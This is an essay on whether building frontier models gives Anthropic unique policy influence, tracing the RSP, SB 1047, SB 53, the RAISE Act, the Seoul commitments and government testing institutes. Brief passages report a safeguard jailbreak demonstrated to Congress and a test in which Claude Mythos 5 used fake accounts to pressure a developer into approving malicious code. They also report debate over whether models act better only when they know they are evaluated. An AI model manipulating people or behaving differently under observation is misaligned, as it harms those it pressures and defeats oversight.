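# Does building frontier AI models give a safety-focused organization unique policy influence?

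## The argument that building frontier models earns policy influence

Frontier AI labs train models at or near the highest level of capability that exists. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells AI models called Claude and warns that the underlying technology could be catastrophic. It has given several reasons for building the technology anyway, including policy influence. On this view, officials will not listen to a safety-focused organization's advice on governing advanced AI unless the organization builds it.

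"Listening" can mean three things here. Access is the opportunity to present views to officials, such as through meetings, testimony or advisory seats. Credibility is how much officials believe what an organization tells them about the technology or its own motives. Policy influence is a change in a law, rule or official decision that would not have happened without the organization. A company can testify before a Senate committee and persuade the senators that its warnings are sincere without changing any bill.

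### From OpenAI's charter to Anthropic's policy team

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the social effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It reasoned that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient," but the charter doesn't explain why. The claim also covers more than policy influence, since a leading lab can shape AGI through what it builds and releases, whatever officials do.

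OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), its newer statement of five commitments, does not repeat the idea that the company's effectiveness depends on technical leadership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes instead that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that labs should not be the only ones making the key decisions. The closest idea in the statement is "iterative deployment," the practice of releasing successive models so that society can learn to cope with each one. This still gives the builder a role in teaching the public, more than lawmakers, about AI.

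Anthropic's original reason for training large models, despite its fears about AI, was primarily safety research, with policy second. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argues that the worst safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods behave as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, demonstrating the danger convincingly will also require large models. A footnote adds that renting access to someone else's model is not enough, because studying a model's internals or retraining it requires having it in-house.

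Only the point about demonstrating danger relates to influencing government. Anthropic wrote that if safety proves close to impossible, its job will be to collect evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous development. If safety proves easy, the company might turn to helping policymakers with structural risks, such as shifts in power between states.

The same month, a reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates, asked where the policy team fitted in. Jack Clark, who led the team, replied through a colleague that he had left it out because the post was already long. He wrote that the team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as they scale and advocated for a few specific causes, including better safety measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It also answered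 requests from officials, which he said had risen sharply since the launch of ChatGPT. Clark had testified in the Senate the year before. For the Congressional AI Caucus, he demonstrated Claude and then broke its safeguards in front of the members, getting it to play along with a question about making rabies airborne.

Clark gave two reasons for spending so much time on these meetings. He thought Anthropic was well placed to give officials good information, including information unfavorable to itself. He also expected that, as the stakes rose, officials would give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so. Only the first reason depends on building models, or at least on working very close to them. A think tank or university department can also start early and be generous with its time.

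### How building is supposed to turn into influence

Clark's comment and Anthropic's later writing describe four ways that building frontier models could bring policy influence. The simplest is that officials seek out the people who build the systems. Anthropic makes this point on its policy page, where it describes itself as having a "front-row seat" to a technology improving faster than most people realize. This assumes that builders know things outsiders do not, which is true for a while. Anthropic, for example, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for research. But the surge of requests that Clark described followed the release of ChatGPT, a rival's product, so some of the demand was for anyone who could explain it.

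The argument's weakest step is the one from access to influence. In February 2026, nearly three years after Clark's comment, Anthropic (2026) conceded that safety-oriented discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level." So by the company's own account, its long access in Washington had changed little there.

Builders can also produce evidence of danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that for years it had been hard to convince most policymakers that AI called for more than a laissez-faire approach, because they saw it as the latest consumer app. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to a company page with the same title as the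 essay. Amodei treats these discoveries as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, and he reports that many policymakers have become more open to acting.

The mechanism has worked for cybersecurity, where other engineers can check a software flaw quickly, but it has so far failed for biological risk, the hazard around which Anthropic built its first strict safeguards. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biological-knowledge tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests could not show that the risk was high. The company backed a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said it weakened the case it could put to governments and other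 companies.

A second difficulty with evidence is that somebody has to build a dangerous capability to demonstrate it. If a rival would have reached Mythos-level hacking ability a few months later anyway, Anthropic contributed an earlier warning and a willingness to publicize the result. Those are valuable, but they are only part of the effect Amodei describes. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier also sped up its rivals, that would offset some of the benefit. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in 2023, when it wrote that safety-motivated research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology.

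Revenue from models can also pay for advocacy on a scale that few charities match. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the two policy proposals that accompanied his essay. In connection with AI's effects on work, Anthropic mentions $350 million on its policy page for policy trials, government partnerships, and nonprofit and academic partners. But it is doubtful that such money gives a safety-focused lab a net advantage, because philanthropists can fund advocacy without training a model, and labs that want weaker rules earn revenue from the same market and can spend it on opposing advocacy.

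The last mechanism, in which a lab's own practice becomes a model for law, has left the best paper trail.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy as a template for law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, becoming the first major AI company to adopt such a document. The idea came from outside the frontier labs, and Anthropic supplied a working example. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the policy's 2026 revision.

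The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train a more powerful one until the required safeguards were in place. Level 3, for example, began where a model became operationally useful for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft by non-state attackers, and ensure that the deployed model never gave out the dangerous information, even when world experts tried to extract it.

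At the UK summit in November 2023, Amodei told governments that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it." He hoped governments would turn the best elements of each company's policy into testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight, rather than write Anthropic's text literally into law. He called the process a "race to the top," in which companies and countries build on each other's ideas.

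Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* repeated the "prototype" claim in October 2024 and added specifics. It recommended that lawmakers require companies to publish RSP-like policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them. It also recommended giving companies an incentive to write good policies, because under transparency alone a company could declare very weak practices.

Parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) spread quickly. In October 2023, a month after the RSP appeared, the UK government issued its own guidance on "responsible capability scaling," which IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compares with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

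The closest match to the original is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed it that May, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the companies as promising, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all." The stopping rule from one company's policy had become part of an international pledge, though it remained voluntary and each company set its own thresholds.

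California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, turned part of this into law. A large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the required contents, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds to critical safety incidents. Because the developer must implement the framework, its own promises gain some legal force, but it still chooses the thresholds, and if it promises little, the framework requires little of it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

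New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

| | Published framework | Rule for stopping | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | Yes | No deployment or further scaling past a dangerous capability level without the matching safeguards | Voluntary; Anthropic can revise it |
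| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's own thresholds | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | None; the developer discloses how it defines and assesses thresholds | Law, with civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | None | Law, with fines |

Karnofsky likewise writes that a requirement to "have an RSP-ish policy" is a substantial part of the most promising regulation so far, but that no legislature has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under defined conditions.

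It is harder to tell how much of the copied part is due to Anthropic's influence. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, as the bill's sources. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements to the report of a California expert working group. But even some of the RSP's critics say it played a role. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* attacks the 2026 revision but credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that SB 53 and RAISE then codified. An earlier reviewer, commenting on LessWrong under *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long-term benefit*, wrote that the RSP was likely a "substantial catalyst" for the Seoul commitments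 and similar policies.

Anthropic's example probably made a framework requirement easier to pass, because legislators could see that companies already followed such frameworks. No one can know whether another lab would have taken up METR's pitch a few months later if Anthropic had not, but OpenAI's quick adoption suggests the delay might have been short.

Karnofsky gives one of at least two reasons the stopping rule stayed out of state law. In the current political climate, he argues, lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does, and they care enormously about whether a practice slows the industry down. Publishing a document is a small burden for a lab, but halting a training run could make it lose its competitive position, and no lab had shown that it would halt one.

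The other reason is that Anthropic stopped asking for much more than disclosure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published two months before the final amendments to SB 53, proposed a mandatory public framework "akin to" the RSP and a ban on lying about compliance with it. The company argued that putting the requirement into law would prevent labs from later withdrawing disclosures they were making voluntarily. The proposal included no thresholds at which labs would have to stop, and it warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive." Amodei later attributed this caution to experience with the RSP. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, he wrote, those that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. When that happens, a statute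 is much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

### The template after February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with a third version that dropped the earlier versions' distinctive promise, which Williams and Freund quote as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards for future models are among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

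This change counts against the claim that a lab's practice shows governments what to require. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat it as permission to weaken their own. The change also seems to conflict with the Seoul pledge that Anthropic signed, under which a company stops when its safeguards fall short. The published summaries of the pledge include no exception for what rivals are doing.

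Anthropic's main reply is that developers face a collective action problem. If one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that some safeguards it had once sketched for very capable models may be impossible for any single firm to implement. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

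Karnofsky adds that the old promise was never as firm as people thought, because the policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. He also argues that the promise had begun to distort the company's judgment. The company was under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered a ruinous pause. The new policy instead requires public Risk Reports every three to six months and a published list of safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to support it, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to make a commitment nobody will keep.

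Karnofsky writes that regulators might conclude that companies' talk of ambitious safeguards means little, or that "We can't leave this up to the companies." He thinks both messages are mostly true and prefers to send true ones. This is a persuasive defense of candor, but it gives less support to the template mechanism, because Karnofsky himself observes that lawmakers copy what labs already do. He also says he does not believe any frontier company will pause significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the RSP never contained a tested stopping rule for a legislature to copy.

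Williams and Freund pointed out that a company that blames a collective action problem should push hard for regulation, and that Anthropic had done less than its own reasoning called for. Four months after the revision, Anthropic asked for considerably more regulation. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

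The accompanying Advanced AI Framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Their developers would have to use independent evaluators to review biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or deter a dangerous deployment, with penalties tied to global revenue. Anthropic says this power goes beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress. The company also opposes any federal law that would override state laws (preemption) unless it is at least as strong as this framework.

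The case for that power rests much more on the Mythos findings than on the RSP. Anthropic is asking officials to impose a stop, but it has told them it cannot promise to stop on its own.

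## The argument that nonprofits, academics and government institutes can match it

If officials listen to labs because labs build models, they should pay less attention to safety-minded organizations that build none. Many such organizations have worked on AI policy since 2023, so this can be checked. The labs clearly had more access to heads of government, but they mostly did not have more influence over the text of laws.

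### Who met officials in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within six months, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had each met the US vice president and the British prime minister.

| Date | Occasion | AI companies | Who else took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2023 | White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Officials only |
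| May 16, 2023 | Senate hearing with Sam Altman | OpenAI, IBM | Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University |
| May 24, 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's meeting with lab heads | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Officials only |
| July 21, 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No outside signatories |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate hearing with Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both computer scientists at universities |
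| September 13, 2023 | First of nine Senate AI Insight Forums | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Union leaders, civil rights groups and researchers, among about 22 guests |
| November 1–2, 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK | Most leading Western labs | 28 countries and dozens of universities and nonprofits |
| April 2024 | Homeland Security's AI safety board | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Academics and civil rights leaders, among 22 members |

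Companies had the small meetings to themselves but shared the large ones with others. At the July hearing, Amodei told senators that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025, according to Perrigo's 2024 *Time* profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. Bengio and Russell, professors who did not run frontier labs, testified beside him and gave equally grave warnings. Senators could therefore hear that AI might be catastrophic from people outside the labs.

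Officials held the company-only meetings partly because they wanted to change how those companies behaved. In the July 2023 commitments, seven firms promised to test their models before release and to protect the weights from theft, and only the firms themselves could make those promises. Such meetings let a lab bargain over its own obligations, a chance that few academics get. They don't show that officials prefer the lab's advice on what the rules should be.

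The first day of the Bletchley summit included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute. On the second day, Sunak gathered a smaller group of governments and companies, which agreed that governments would help test new models before release. Later summits moved away from this approach. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contrasts the 2023 declaration's focus on safety with the New Delhi text's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures," a framing close to the Trump administration's.

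By 2024, Anthropic had routine access to government. Amodei arrived late to one of Perrigo's interviews because of a call from a "senior government official," and several employees held security clearances. Perrigo also found that many people in the AI safety community thought Amodei more credible than his rivals because in 2022 Anthropic had held back the first Claude, which it had already built. But Amodei said he could not yet tell government officials that AI was a "clear and present danger," because "I don't think it would be credible."

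Companies still held the places at the highest-level AI policy talks in 2026. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page pact sets out four levels of checks on each company, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. It appears to be entirely voluntary. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that it mentions no consequences for companies that fall short, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

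Amodei's place at that meeting is good evidence for the access claim. Anthropic was too important to leave out, even though Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" and President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX." But Nvidia, whose main business is chips, was also too important to leave out, which suggests that economic weight matters at least as much as building frontier models. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start." It includes outside evaluators, which he had proposed in June and OpenAI also wanted, but it doesn't give the government power to block a release.

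### The case that this access does harm

Scholars of AI ethics and accountability accept that the labs have this access, but object to what the labs do with it. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that the letter's talk of powerful future minds distracted from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering model outputs.

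Their point about agenda-setting concerns expertise as well as priorities, because whoever defines the danger also defines who counts as an expert on it. If the danger is a future superhuman system, the leading experts are the people closest to building one. But the experts on a hiring tool that screens out disabled applicants include those applicants, and the company is the one accused of causing harm.

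Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute extended this to remedies in their 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*. They argued that companies should have to show that their products do no harm, and warned that a policy built around audits could strengthen the firms that design and pay for them. The 2026 accord fits that warning. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves AI developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo something similar about policies like Anthropic's RSP. He did not mind companies publishing them, but he wanted governments to regulate enough that companies would not be "setting their own thresholds."

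There is some evidence that industry influences AI policy through agenda-setting. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel. These are informed opinions, though, and the paper did not measure what the influence changed.

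*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives a more recent example. When the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause, the companies used the moment to promote their own safety work shortly before their planned stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk was again "deprioritizing" present dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years.

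The claim that a focus on future risks draws attention away from present ones is harder to establish. California's SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risk, but Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, when the labs' access was at its height, and the European Union's AI Act covers hiring, credit and policing. Nonprofits that sell no models have also campaigned on catastrophic risk, so the labs did not put it on the agenda alone.

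The accountability scholars' work also counters the claim that an organization must build a dangerous system to show that it is dangerous. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, used photographs of more than a thousand faces to test three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test required only the access that any customer had. Buolamwini testified to Congress in May 2019, the same month that San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition. The study was surely not the only cause of the ban, but it gave lawmakers a figure to cite. This approach works for products already on sale, but it would not have revealed an unreleased model's abilities.

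### What organizations without models changed

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, produced one of the best-known statements in AI policy. The single sentence, published on May 30, 2023, called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it aloud in her annual address that September. The statement proposed no policy, and no clause of any law can be traced to it. Part of its influence also came from its signatories, who included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The nonprofit conceived and organized the statement, but the warning was more newsworthy because people building the technology had signed it.

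Nonprofits had a much more direct effect on the text of legislation in California. The center's advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action. Sponsors of a California bill typically help draft it and organize support. The bill, carried by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It passed both houses before Newsom vetoed it. Three groups that did not build frontier models had gotten a detailed safety bill to the governor, which no lab had done. The causal evidence that they shaped the bill's text is strong. The bill did not become law, but its veto led to the next attempt.

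The clearest case in Washington is RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in writing the order, drawing partly on a recording of a RAND staff meeting. If so, a think tank helped create the first binding federal requirement for frontier labs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

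Bordelon also reported the main criticism of these groups, which concerns their funding. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that worked on AI. Critics saw a billionaire's network steering officials toward distant catastrophes. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' work. The fellows had access to policymakers, but Bordelon did not link any particular clause to them.

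This funding complicates the comparison between nonprofits and labs, because some of the same people are involved in both. Perrigo reports that Moskovitz was also among Anthropic's earliest investors. When Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's critics therefore cannot treat every nonprofit success as independent of the labs. But the overlap doesn't justify crediting Anthropic with those successes, since the philanthropists could have paid for the same work if Anthropic had never trained a model.

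Drafting a bill can also fail to change the law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote a UK bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support.

A group of academics has the best-documented influence. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report recommended greater transparency from developers, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system.

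SB 53 had begun that year as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing power. In July, a few weeks after the final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. He said he had crafted the bill to match the group's findings, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. The governor, who had commissioned the report, later signed the bill. The timing, Wiener's statement and the governor's role make this claim of influence better supported than almost any other in AI law.

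Wiener had a reason to give the report generous credit, since he needed Newsom's signature. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, yet a year later he signed another bill aimed at large developers. The working group probably gave him a reason to accept a milder version of the bill he had vetoed. If so, the academics' influence came as much from their appointment to the group as from their expertise.

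Labs also influenced this process. In its response to the draft, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "already reflect industry best practices," gave its own RSP as an example and offered further feedback. The academics may therefore have helped write a lab's practice into law. When Wiener narrowed SB 53 in early September 2025, Politico's headline referred to apparent input from OpenAI and others. The academics also had some ties to the industry, as Li had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, and had publicly opposed SB 1047.

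### Whether a government institute can know as much as a lab

An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises officials, might offer a lab's technical knowledge without its commercial interest. The UK's institute is the strongest example. Sunak's government set it up in 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in funding, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The institute reported having more than a hundred technical staff in 2025. Its US counterpart started with about $10 million.

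The UK institute's testers can find things that a developer has missed or would rather explain differently. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both Anthropic and the institute found it the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they realized they were being evaluated. An official who heard only from Anthropic would have missed that disagreement, which is important for deciding whether the problem is solved. The incident also embarrassed the institute, because its test had let the model reach a real person.

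Testing a finished model still reveals less than building one. Anthropic's *Core views* argued that some safety research needs a model in-house, and an institute usually sees neither the training run nor the company's unreleased plans. Even extensive testing can miss a weakness. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of a model's safeguards (Quartz, 2026). Within days of the June launch, the US government restricted foreign access to the models because the Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, but officials had acted on their own technical judgment against the developer's, which a government dependent on labs for advice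 would struggle to do.

The larger weakness is that the UK institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and is restricted to approved partners, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays the *Financial Times*' account that Anthropic declined to submit the model while giving similar US organizations access. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

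A fuller explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic was therefore probably complying with its own government rather than avoiding scrutiny. This isn't certain, because the UK institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model around the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

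The episode ended in the institute's favor. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on October 12 that the administration had dropped its request, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said testing before release would continue. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change, so the institute regained access through diplomacy. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

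The US center has the opposite problem, because it may be too close to the labs' home government. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it also relies on companies to submit models voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the center, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office. If the president regards AI risk as a hoax, even technically excellent staff may struggle to publish a finding that suggests otherwise.

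| | Access to officials | Technical information | Documented effect on text | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Highest, including private meetings with heads of government | Full view of their own models, including training | Voluntary pledges; their safety frameworks served as an example for SB 53 | Low, since the rules apply to them |
| Advocacy nonprofits | Good with state legislators, weaker in the White House | Mostly public models and research | Sponsored SB 1047 (vetoed) and SB 53 (law) | No product to sell, but some share funders with Anthropic |
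| Think tanks and fellows | High, often working inside government offices | Varies; some staff see classified material | RAND's reported role in the 2023 executive order (revoked) | Debated because of Open Philanthropy's funding |
| Academics | High when officials appoint them | Published research and what labs disclose | California's working group, whose report shaped SB 53 | Fairly high, though some have ties to companies |
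| Government institutes | Built in | Models before release, if labs and the US government allow it | No clause of a law clearly traced to their tests | Free of commercial interest but exposed to political pressure |

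## The argument that commercial interest shapes a lab's advocacy, and the test of SB 1047

When a frontier AI lab advises lawmakers on AI regulation, the rules under discussion affect its own costs. Many people in the AI safety community share Anthropic's fears about the technology but think those costs have shaped what the company asks for. These critics believe that Anthropic gained influence over policy by building frontier models and used it to weaken regulation.

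Some of the critics' evidence is public, but some comes from people they do not name. In posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, they claim that Anthropic's staff argued against mandatory RSPs in private meetings in Europe, and that the company is more hostile to regulation in private than in public. They also claim that its leaders tried to kill California's SB 1047 and softened only because employees objected. One critic tried to get such accounts on the record, with the speaker and meeting identified, but the sources declined. The claims may be true, since officials and employees can have good reasons to stay anonymous, but outsiders can't check them.

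SB 1047 makes a better test because Anthropic put its requests in writing, in two letters that are now public.

### What Anthropic asked for in July 2024

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on behalf of three advocacy groups, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for managing catastrophic risk that resembled Anthropic's RSP. The July 2024 version of the bill set legal standards for the plan. For example, the developer's testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance. The state could also sue a developer for large penalties over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred (pre-harm enforcement).

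On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support this version. It promised support only if the committee made every change Anthropic proposed. Under its alternative, developers would have to publish an SSP and be honest about whether they followed it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a poor SSP contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause the harm.

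Anthropic argued for this liability more forcefully than one might expect from a company that would bear it. It wrote that courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. But AI developers can train a system to avoid destructive behavior, Anthropic argued, so they should have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

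Anthropic defended its other main requests largely by citing its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic had written the first such policy and was still learning how to use it, so it argued that a state agency might well require the wrong things and lock the industry into them.

The table lists the main requests. Its second column follows Anthropic's own description of the amended bill in August.

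| Request | Adopted? | Reason Anthropic gave | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to a missing or ignored SSP, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risk | Mostly, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before harm | Best practices are unsettled, so the state may enforce the wrong ones | Fewer penalties and more freedom over its own precautions |
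| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some of its powers moved to another state agency | Its mandate was vague, and it lacked experience of building frontier models | No specialist regulator |
| Drop customer checks for cloud providers | No | They duplicated federal requirements | Little direct benefit, but less work for Amazon, its investor and cloud provider |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees who report false statements about an SSP or breaches of it | No | Broad wording could encourage leaks unrelated to catastrophic risk | Fewer leaks and legal claims |
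| Extend incident reporting from 72 hours to 15 days | No | A short deadline would distract people responding to the incident | More time before disclosing a problem |
| Make the quality of the SSP count toward liability after a catastrophe | Yes | Companies need an incentive to write effective plans | A possible cost, since a poor plan would increase its liability |

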